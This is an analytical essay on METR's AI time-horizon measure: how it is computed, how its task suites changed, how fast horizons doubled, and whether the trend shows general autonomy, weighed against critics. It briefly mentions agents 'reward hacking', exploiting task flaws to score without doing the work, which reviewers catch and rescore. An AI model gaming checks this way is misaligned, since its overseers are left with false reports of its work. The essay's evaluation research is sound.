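# Does the doubling of AI task horizons measure general autonomy?

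## How the time horizon is measured and how fast it has grown

The time horizon measures how capable AI agents are in terms of human working time. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so it can take many steps towards a goal. An agent with a time horizon of two hours has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

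METR's chart of this growth is well known outside the field. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-examination of the chart, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the long-run doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. They add that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development. Many people also read it as evidence that AI is becoming generally autonomous, able to take on any kind of work and finish it alone. Whether the chart supports that reading depends first on what METR measures and on which tasks.

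METR developed the time horizon in response to problems with ordinary AI benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues write that benchmark tasks are often artificial and often chosen because current models fail at them. Models soon reach the top of the scale, so no single test can compare GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts both models on the same scale. The statistics come from item response theory, which is used in standardised exams to estimate the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR replaced the estimated difficulty with the time a human takes to complete the task, which can be measured directly.

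### Timing people, then running agents

METR first times human professionals as they attempt the tasks. It hires people who work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the original paper, METR collected more than 800 of these attempts, called human baselines, totaling 2,529 hours.

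The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so a single very slow attempt counts for less. Failed attempts are excluded, although on the longer tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on its researchers' estimates. These times may not track how difficult a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian found a poor match for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long.

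The people METR hires also start each task with no prior context. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

METR then connects the AI model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and runs it in a loop, and adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks. It runs the resulting agent several times on each task in the full set, because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The original paper used eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. In each run, the agent works without help until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or the amount of text processed. Reviewers then look for "reward hacks", runs in which the agent got its score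 by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work, and rescore them where necessary. The whole evaluation involves about a thousand runs and takes at least one to two weeks.

### From successes and failures to a horizon

At this point METR has, for each agent, a long list of successes and failures and the human time that belongs to each. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between certainty and zero:

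P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log2 h − log2 t)))

Here P is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the length of the task in human time, and h and b are two numbers that METR fits to the agent's record. The logarithms are to base 2, so each doubling of task length is one step, whether from one hour to two or from 10 hours to 20. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, exp(0) is 1, and P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of b sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer.

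Suppose an agent has a horizon of 2 hours and a slope b of 0.6. A 30-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the bracket equals 2 and the exponent is −1.2. Since exp(−1.2) is about 0.30, P is 1/1.30, or about 77%. An 8-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, and the same arithmetic gives a success rate of about 23%. For tasks that take a person 32 hours, the rate is about 8%. Success therefore declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at two hours.

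The formula also gives horizons at other success rates. For 80%, the exponential term has to equal 0.25, which happens when the task length is 2 hours halved 2.31 times, or about 24 minutes. That is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

With a steeper slope, b = 1.2, an agent with the same two-hour horizon would succeed on about 92% of half-hour tasks. METR's original method fitted a separate slope for each agent. Nguyen and Fithian confirm a later finding, from a research note for METR, that one slope shared by all agents predicts held-out results better, and they use the shared-slope version as their baseline. If agents do share a slope, their success curves differ mainly in position, and the horizon captures most of the difference between agents.

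Many of METR's tasks come in families of similar tasks, and an agent that can do one task in a family can usually do the others. METR therefore weights each task by the inverse square root of the size of its family, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three independent ones. To measure growth, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

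Kwa and colleagues estimate the horizons without using release dates, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding and not an assumption of the method, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. To gauge the uncertainty, Kwa and colleagues randomly resampled the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and recalculated the results each time. The error bars on any one model are wide, but the errors are mostly correlated across models. If the sampled tasks happen to suit AI agents, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the slope of the trend hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend more than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an independent reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), supports them. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while the horizons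 were less stable.

### What the tasks are

The original task suite, now called TH1.0, had 170 tasks from three sources. The shortest were 66 "software atomic actions", single steps of a programmer's work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, which takes about three seconds, the agent has to pick out the shell script from four file names. METR wrote these tasks to place models from before 2023 on the scale, because those models could do almost nothing longer.

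Most of the rest, 97 tasks, come from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, and range from one minute to 30 hours. One of the one-minute tasks is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, the agent receives examples of data in two formats, works out the conversion rules, and writes a script that applies them. Eight-hour tasks are substantial projects. One requires the agent to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, without breaking any of the program's functions. Kwa and colleagues judge that the shortest tasks with economic value as standalone projects take about an hour.

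The third source is RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems in machine learning. METR rates each as an eight-hour task. An agent succeeds on a problem if it matches the average score people reached in runs of seven to nine hours. On HCAST tasks with a graded score, an agent must reach the same target METR set for the human testers.

METR designed all 170 tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with a program that scores the result. Such tasks are called verifiable tasks. This design matters a good deal for what the horizon can show.

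In January 2026 METR replaced the suite with a larger one, TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, dropped 15 and revised 53, many of them because the description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or agents could cheat. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR also moved its tests from its in-house software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The switch made little difference to the estimates.

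The change of tasks had a larger effect. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. One version of GPT-4 went from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214. METR attributes this to a slightly different distribution of difficulty in the new tasks. Both GPT-5 estimates are correct for their own suites, because a horizon is always measured on a particular collection of tasks. It can change by half or more when that collection changes.

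Within months, TH1.1 also became too easy to measure the best models precisely. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the suite had few tasks long enough to defeat the model, and with so few failures the curve used to estimate the horizon is hard to fit. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

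METR built TH2, the suite behind the November 2026 figures, to address that ceiling. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. The 27-hour figure comes from the new tasks with checkable answers. METR also tested models on a few tasks that call for judgement, such as designing an evaluation that its own staff would find useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. The 27-hour figure therefore depends largely on how long someone thinks the tasks would take, unlike horizons of about an hour, which are based mostly on the times METR's testers needed.

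### Growth from seconds to days

The table shows the time horizons of some of the best-known models. The task suites differ from row to row, so the table is a better guide to the scale of the change than to exact ratios.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Task suite | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | TH1.0 | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | TH1.1 | METR |
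| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes (32–106) | TH1.1 | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours (1.2–3.4) | TH1.1 | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) | TH1.1 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) | TH1.1 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5.3–66) | TH1.1 | Cotra |
| Longest among public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours | TH2 | Kinniment and colleagues |

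The often-quoted starting point of "about an hour" is the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when METR first published its results in March 2025. METR put that horizon at 56 minutes on the old task suite and 60 minutes on the new one.

The estimated doubling time depends on the period and the task suite. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. They saw signs that growth had sped up towards the end of that period, with OpenAI's o3 well above the long-run trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, against about 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. METR's newer suite, TH1.1, gave 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models released since 2023 (165 on the old suite), and 89 days for those released since 2024 (109 on the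 old suite).

Other sets of software tasks can also give different growth rates. Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, and got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own suites. They suspect that the benchmark's time estimates, which assume people who know the code well, understate how long outsiders need for the easier problems.

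Kinniment and colleagues give a doubling time of 3.6 months for November 2026, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. Faisal, citing *The Information*, reports the same doubling time. He also writes that models can now finish tasks of about a work week, which is less precise than METR's figure of 27 hours, or between three and four eight-hour days. The time horizon grew from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months. That is one doubling every 4.2 months, which is within the interval and so consistent with the estimate.

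METR's original chart showed a doubling every seven months, although Faisal and Newsroom America both say four. Four months is close to the later TH1.1 estimate for models released since 2023, so the error hides most of the change in pace between the long-run trend and the recent one. The seven-month figure averages over six years, and METR's estimates for models since 2024 were already 89 to 109 days, or about three to three and a half months. Comparing seven months with 3.6 therefore wrongly suggests that progress suddenly doubled its speed in 2026. There is good evidence of a faster pace since 2024, but the November figure alone is not evidence of a further acceleration during 2026.

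Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. With a doubling time of seven months, horizons grow a little more than threefold in a year, and with 3.6 months they grow tenfold. The two ends of METR's interval correspond to about fivefold and about fiftyfold growth a year, which is one reason forecasts from the same chart can differ so much.

### Two common misreadings

The hours in a 27-hour horizon measure how long the tasks take a person, not how long an agent works by itself. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mainly because they take fewer steps, since they often write a program in one go where a person would build it piece by piece, and they have less to look up. METR does not publish the agents' times, which vary with the company serving the model and the exact set-up.

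An agent can also run for a very long time without having a long horizon. METR gives the example of solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row. This is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one problem without talking to one another. METR wants its long tasks to be coherent pieces of work that people can't divide so easily. In its typical multi-hour task, an agent debugs a complex system in which every repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

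The other mistake is to assume that agents succeed at every task shorter than their horizon. In the worked example above, an agent with a two-hour horizon failed almost a quarter of half-hour tasks. The 50% success rate at the horizon is also an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of completing any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on around a third of them and failed every time on another third. Its results on the rest varied from run to run.

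For a third of the tasks in that band, running GPT-5 repeatedly achieved nothing. Something other than length made those tasks too hard for it, and the time horizon does not identify what. If every attempt at every task had an even chance of success, users could run the agent several times and keep the best result, provided they could recognise it, but that approach would not help with these tasks.

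### What general autonomy would involve

When METR announced TH1.1, it described the time horizon as a method "for measuring the autonomous capabilities of AI models". This is right in one sense, because the agents get no help during a run. But general autonomy is broader: it is the ability to pursue goals over long periods, reliably, in varied and unclear situations, with little human direction. That involves four abilities, and an agent could improve at one without improving much at the others. A longer time horizon is evidence of general autonomy only to the extent that all four improve with it.

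General autonomy requires, among other things, breadth across domains. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR says that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do every intellectual task a person could do in two hours. An agent that handles days of programming but only minutes of bookkeeping or experimental design is a capable specialist. Judging breadth therefore requires evidence on whether horizons in other fields are about as long and are growing about as fast.

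Autonomy also depends on reliability. People can leave an agent alone only if it usually succeeds, or at least if they can predict which jobs it will fail. A 50% horizon was a sensible choice for tracking progress, because the middle of the curve is the easiest part to estimate, but few employers would let someone who failed half their assignments work unsupervised. Judging autonomy therefore requires knowing how much shorter the horizon is at success rates of 80% or 99%.

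General autonomy also requires coping with unclear goals and poor feedback. METR's tasks come with instructions, and a program checks whether the result is good enough. Much real work starts from a vague request, and people may not learn for months whether they did it well. Kwa and colleagues read the transcripts of 63 failed runs, 31 by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model. They noticed that agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information that nobody had pointed them to.

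The last is sustained self-direction, which means deciding what to do next over a long stretch of work, noticing when a plan has failed, and changing course without being told. The time horizon is most relevant to autonomy here, because a long, indivisible task requires some of this ability. The same transcripts suggest how it developed. GPT-4 failed in 12 of its 31 runs because it kept repeating an action that had not worked, and o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, though its failures came on harder tasks. Even so, METR chooses the goal of each task and sets the limits of the run. A fully self-directed agent would also have to decide which problems are worth working on, and keep working on them when nobody has defined where the task ends.

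## The case that the trend shows general autonomy growing

The broad reading of METR's chart is that AI agents' breadth, reliability, handling of unclear goals and self-direction are all improving together, and that the improvement is easiest to measure in software. If so, agents that can complete longer programming tasks are also getting better at independent work in general, even if some fields lag behind.

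Versions of this view are common. Benjamin Todd, a commentator on AI, called METR's time-horizon chart "perhaps the most important single piece of evidence" for expecting very capable AI soon, and ErnestScribbler notes that others call it "the most important chart in the world". *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project, describes METR's suite as the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. METR's staff are usually more careful. Cotra praises the time horizon as the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive, which is a claim about communication. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which announced the chart in 2025, predicted that "generalist autonomous agents" would handle a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend lasted another two to four years,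 and "generalist" implies abilities well beyond software.

### Skills that long tasks share

The argument starts from an observation in that announcement that agents often have the skills and knowledge for each step of a job but fail to string the steps together. In early 2025 models beat experts on many exam-style questions, yet they could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

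In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, said that exam benchmarks get harder by requiring more expertise, while the time horizon largely leaves expertise out because METR times people who already have it. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that qualified people might take about as long to multiply two-digit numbers by hand as to solve a simple differential equation, although the equation seems harder. Rein thought leaving out that kind of difficulty was an advantage. He said the remaining difficulty is closer to the number of actions a task requires, and so perhaps to "agency more broadly", though he did not want to over-claim.

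A long task can be hard even when each step is easy, because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps. It has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 69 times is roughly one half. To get through 138 steps with the same odds, it must halve its error rate or learn to notice and repair its mistakes. It also has to plan the work and keep track of what it has already done. Work other than coding requires these skills too. An accountant closing a company's books, for example, has to plan, catch errors and remember which accounts are finished.

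The horizon also partly measures expertise, not only these skills. One of METR's longer tasks is to find two inputs that produce the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for making digital fingerprints of data. Rein described this task as testing expertise more than long chains of action. A model that knew the published attacks better could pass it without being any better at sustained work.

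Rein accepted that AI developers concentrate on software, so horizons there overestimate what agents can do elsewhere. But he argued that if the developers' methods are general, applying them to other fields may be mostly a matter of commercial effort. This is a weaker claim than saying that the skills themselves transfer. If only the methods transfer, an agent that has learned to debug programs can't run an office until someone builds suitable training tasks and finds a way to score them. A longer software horizon today would then be evidence of wider autonomy later.

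### One trend across very different models

Proponents argue that task horizons have risen steadily across the very different models on METR's chart, so the trend probably reflects something more general than the quirks of one design. GPT-2 only continued a piece of text, and Rein said it fails completely in the loop of tools that METR gives to newer models. Researchers can still test it on very short tasks, for example by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Later models use tools, and since 2024 developers have also trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

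Rein had not expected the trend to be so regular. He thought progress would depend on haphazard decisions by individual companies, and was "extremely skeptical" of plotting it against time. He now sees the trend as closer to an economic model, in which competing firms keep putting more resources into training.

That explanation makes the trend less likely to be an accident, but it weakens the case that the trend reflects general ability. Steadily growing investment in a narrow skill could produce steady growth in that skill too. The growth has also not been perfectly steady, since the pace picked up in 2024. Judging how broad the improvement is requires comparing horizons with results on other kinds of test.

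### What general capability scores add

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, allows that comparison. It combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI likens it to an IQ test because it is meant to capture a broad ability useful across many tasks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the same kind of curve that METR uses:

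score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The model scores 50% when C equals D, and about 73% when C is one unit higher and a is 1. METR's formula uses the logarithm of the horizon for capability and the logarithm of human time for difficulty. Ho and colleagues instead infer difficulty from the scores alone.

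They can do this because the tests overlap. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each of them. The team fitted all the capabilities and difficulties together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks but no release dates, computing budgets or task lengths. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

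Ho and colleagues then tested how closely capability moves with the time horizon. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models METR had measured, and used the rest to check it. The R² was 0.85, which means that capability accounted for about 85% of the variation in log horizons. Their line is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

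GPT-5's capability of 2.65 gives 181 minutes, between METR's estimates of 138 and 214 minutes on its two task suites.

Single benchmarks generally did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real programming problems, had a negative R², so it predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average would have. This supports the broad reading, because a wide mix of tests predicted software horizons better than a well-known software test did. But the evidence is thin, since the comparison involved only about 26 models, with around ten in the checking group, and individual benchmarks had data on even fewer.

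*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's blog post, found an even closer match, with an R² above 0.99 for the version of the index that Anthropic calculates with its internal benchmarks. The consultant read the values off a published plot, and they cover only one developer's models. The fitted line predicted a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but Kinniment and colleagues later reported 27 hours for the best public models on METR's newer suite. Either the line overestimates the horizons of the strongest models, or the new tasks are harder than old ones of the same length.

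If one underlying ability drives results on programming, mathematics and reasoning tests, then a model that improves at programming has probably improved at the others too. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and only modestly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different ones.

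Release dates inflate these correlations. Nearly any test will rank a 2025 model above GPT-2, so even unrelated tests can correlate, just as shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. Epoch AI gives this warning itself and points out that METR's results range from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. The correlations would be better evidence if they held equally well among models released within a few months of each other.

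### The objection that companies train for every test

Scores could also rise together because developers train their models for all the prominent benchmarks at once. If so, the index and the time horizon don't confirm each other, and gains on both are weak evidence of how well the models would do on tasks they weren't trained for.

The results of Ho and colleagues partly answer the objection that time horizons merely reflect training for coding tests. If they did, SWE-bench Verified should have predicted horizons well, but it did not. A single general score predicts most other benchmark results fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on the benchmarks with more than 40 scores, which makes the effects of companies' specialisation visible as exceptions. Claude models did better than their general score predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests models with images as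 well as text, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Rein's argument about methods also helps here, since companies can train models for any subject that is profitable.

This reply works best for abilities that someone can test and score. Every benchmark in the index must produce a number between 0 and 1, and METR's suites consist mainly of verifiable tasks, so what they both measure may partly be the ability to do work with checkable answers. Epoch AI analyzed several capability measures, including the ECI, and found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warned that it might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

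The same doubt applies to more recent claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats a doubling in the pace of ECI progress at Anthropic as a sign that capabilities in general are advancing twice as fast. The common factor is good evidence that software progress goes along with progress in mathematics and other tested subjects, but much weaker evidence about managing people or choosing a research question.

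### The reply to scepticism about current methods

Many sceptics say that language models lack something that general agents need, such as common sense, original thought or the ability to keep learning on the job. Proponents of the broad reading reply that if long tasks require the missing ability, horizons should stop growing at the length where it becomes essential. Horizons have grown from seconds to more than a day, and each doubling leaves fewer lengths at which that could happen.

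In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes the past decade as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". He still takes seriously the limits in continual learning (learning from experience while at work) and data efficiency (models need far more examples than people do). He thinks either could plausibly reach human level within a few years, but is unsure.

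Continual learning complicates this use of the trend. An agent may finish a one-day task by keeping notes and rereading them, but a year-long job would require it to get better at the job. Growth up to 27 hours therefore refutes the strongest claims, that current methods could never sustain work at that scale, but there could still be a barrier at a month.

Some proponents also expect growth to accelerate. Todd asks what skill an AI that completes multi-month tasks could lack that would stop it from completing multi-year ones. If there is none, horizons should eventually rise sharply, because the agent can carry on indefinitely. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) calls this a "good argument" that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon, but says there is little data on how sharply growth would accelerate. METR also says it is unclear whether an AI with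 a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so results on them can't show which.

Todd also says the argument could fail if reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, works well on tasks of about an hour but not on longer, messier ones, where good rewards are hard to design. That would produce very clever assistants that still could not work autonomously. Horizons have since grown well past an hour, so progress did not stall at the length he first suggested, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

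Software ability could also lead to general autonomy without transferring directly to other kinds of work, by speeding up the invention of better AI. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI first automates coding, then AI research as a whole, and the resulting systems go on to surpass people in nearly every kind of mental work. The time horizon would then be important even if it measures only software ability, but as a way to forecast general autonomy rather than measure it.

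The group now relies less on the time horizon for forecasting. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) still described it as the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

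### What should happen if the broad reading is right

The broad reading can hold even if agents are better at some kinds of work than others. When horizons grow exponentially, a constant ratio between the horizons for two kinds of work amounts to a fixed delay. If horizons in some field are a tenth as long as in software but double equally often, that field is 3.3 doublings behind. The delay is about 23 months with a seven-month doubling time, and 12 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Similarly, Todd expects progress on messy tasks and at higher success rates to come later but at a similar pace, and he expects much the same for work that requires a lot of background knowledge.

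The growth rates therefore matter more than the levels. If a gap keeps widening, the delay grows with it, and the argument fails for that kind of work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is happening with work inside AI companies. The table shows what to expect in each of the main disputes if the broad reading is correct.

| Point of dispute | Expected if the broad reading is right | Evidence against it |
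|---|---|---|
| Human time as a measure of difficulty | Tasks get harder for agents as they get longer, mainly because they involve more connected steps | Length matters little once other features of the task are taken into account |
| Short tasks that agents fail | Such failures become rarer as horizons grow | The same kinds of short task defeat one generation of models after another |
| Higher success rates | 80% and 99% horizons double about as often as 50% horizons | Reliability falls further and further behind |
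| Messy work | Success is lower but improves at a similar pace | Progress stalls when goals or feedback are unclear |
| Fields outside software | Horizons may be shorter, but they double about as often | Some fields barely move while software advances |
| Work inside AI companies | Agents handle longer real projects as their test horizons grow | Test horizons grow much faster than the projects agents can handle |
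| Open-ended abilities | Agents get better at judgement and at choosing problems | Agents finish longer assignments but choose no better |
| Extrapolation | Growth continues, and may accelerate | Growth levels off where good training rewards run out |

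## The case for a narrower reading

METR interprets its time-horizon chart more narrowly than many of the people who share it. It considers the measurement sound but thinks they infer too much from it. In its view, the time horizon shows how hard a technical task an agent can manage, and other kinds of work need their own figures. Some critics go further and argue that the measurement is poor, that results from real work contradict the forecasts people base on it, or that its exponential shape reveals little about ability.

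### How METR interprets the time horizon

METR concentrates on software, machine learning and cybersecurity rather than trying to sample human work in general. Rein told AXRP that this is partly because the danger that most concerns METR is AI taking over AI research and rapidly speeding up its own development, which would depend on those skills. Software is also easier to score, since a program can check whether code works but not whether a short story is good.

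On its results page, METR considers whether an eight-hour horizon would mean that AI can automate all jobs. It answers no, for three reasons.

One reason for a narrower reading is that METR's task lengths reflect the work of a new hire or freelance contractor, not of someone who already knows the project. If a payment system breaks, the engineer who built it may know at once which file to open, while a contractor may spend the morning learning how the system works. METR's task lengths include that learning time. This is fair to the agent, which also starts without context, but a company choosing between an agent and its own engineer would be comparing the agent with someone who already knows the system.

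METR also expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to "range over several orders of magnitude" (factors of ten). In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, writes that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle software tasks of an hour or more, yet Kwa put its horizon for making coffee in the physical world at only about two minutes.

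Finally, most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work, and it found in its tests that agents did worse on messier tasks.

METR's interpretation is still compatible with much of the broad reading. METR reports similar exponential growth in the other fields it examined, though from different starting points. Agents may therefore be improving at many kinds of work, even though METR rejects the idea that one number describes their ability at all of them.

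In his note, Kwa also says he still supports using the horizon to turn benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with people. Because it has grown over several orders of magnitude, he thinks it also shows how fast models are improving at software and research tasks. He considers the most important results to be the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the projection that horizons would reach one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. The error bars on a single model have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so he sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

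He also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

The note gives a reason to expect METR's tasks to overestimate agents' real-world performance. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for training, and AI companies train their models extensively on such tasks. To avoid the overestimate, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the ones the companies use, which Kwa says is hard. This problem would remain even if METR timed people perfectly.

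METR was less cautious in its 2025 announcement, where it predicted "generalist autonomous agents", than it is on the results page now. Rein also said that METR's staff disagree about how good current systems are. The results page and Kwa's note are better guides to METR's position because they were written after METR saw how people misread the chart.

### Critics who say the chart misleads

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication *Transformer*, Nathan Witkin argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the chart. He considers the tasks so tidy that METR should have made the results on the messier half its headline. He also argues that the human times for HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the original suite, are unreliable because METR timed few people, recruited them mainly through its staff's contacts and paid them by the hour.

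Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. METR acknowledges that about a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which may be in the models' training data. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's original suite. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. A model that has memorised a solution can pass a long task without being able to do long tasks in general. The worry is reasonable, but Witkin doesn't compare results on public and private tasks, which would show how much memorisation helped.

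Witkin rejects the usual defence that errors in the human times leave the slope of the trend unchanged, because he thinks the errors are larger for long tasks. A specialist couldn't finish a very short task much faster than the recorded time, but might finish a "long" task in a fraction of it. Correcting the times would narrow the gap between short and long tasks, so the true doubling time would be longer than METR's estimate.

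This is right in principle, but it has a limited effect on the long-run trend. Kwa points out that METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, which is 13.3 doublings. If METR overstated the length of the longest tasks tenfold and timed the shortest correctly, with the error growing steadily in between, about ten doublings would remain. The trend would still be exponential, but its doubling time would be a little over nine months instead of seven.

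The recent trend is more vulnerable because it covers a smaller range. The rise from one hour to 27 hours is only 4.75 doublings in 20 months. If METR overstated 27-hour tasks by a factor of two relative to one-hour tasks, the doubling time over that period would rise from 4.2 months to 5.3. Kwa passes on a similar warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no recorded human completion times. Witkin's objections are therefore a good reason to doubt precise claims about recent acceleration, though they don't justify discarding the chart.

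Naam criticizes the forecasts that people build on METR's chart. He praises METR's researchers and doesn't blame them for working without data on real use. He compares the forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about how AI performs on their own staff's work, and finds that the forecast horizons are from about 30 to more than 100 times longer and that the gap is widening. He concludes that forecasters should now rely on evidence from real work, and he wants Anthropic to publish figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

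However, Naam's main comparison uses horizons estimated from models' scores on the ECI rather than horizons METR measured, so some of the gap could come from that conversion. Naam answers this objection, along with the objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

### Lewis's argument about scales

Claims that AI ability is growing exponentially, or speeding up, require a scale on which equal steps are equal gains in ability. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists. This problem would remain even if METR's tasks were realistic and its timings perfect.

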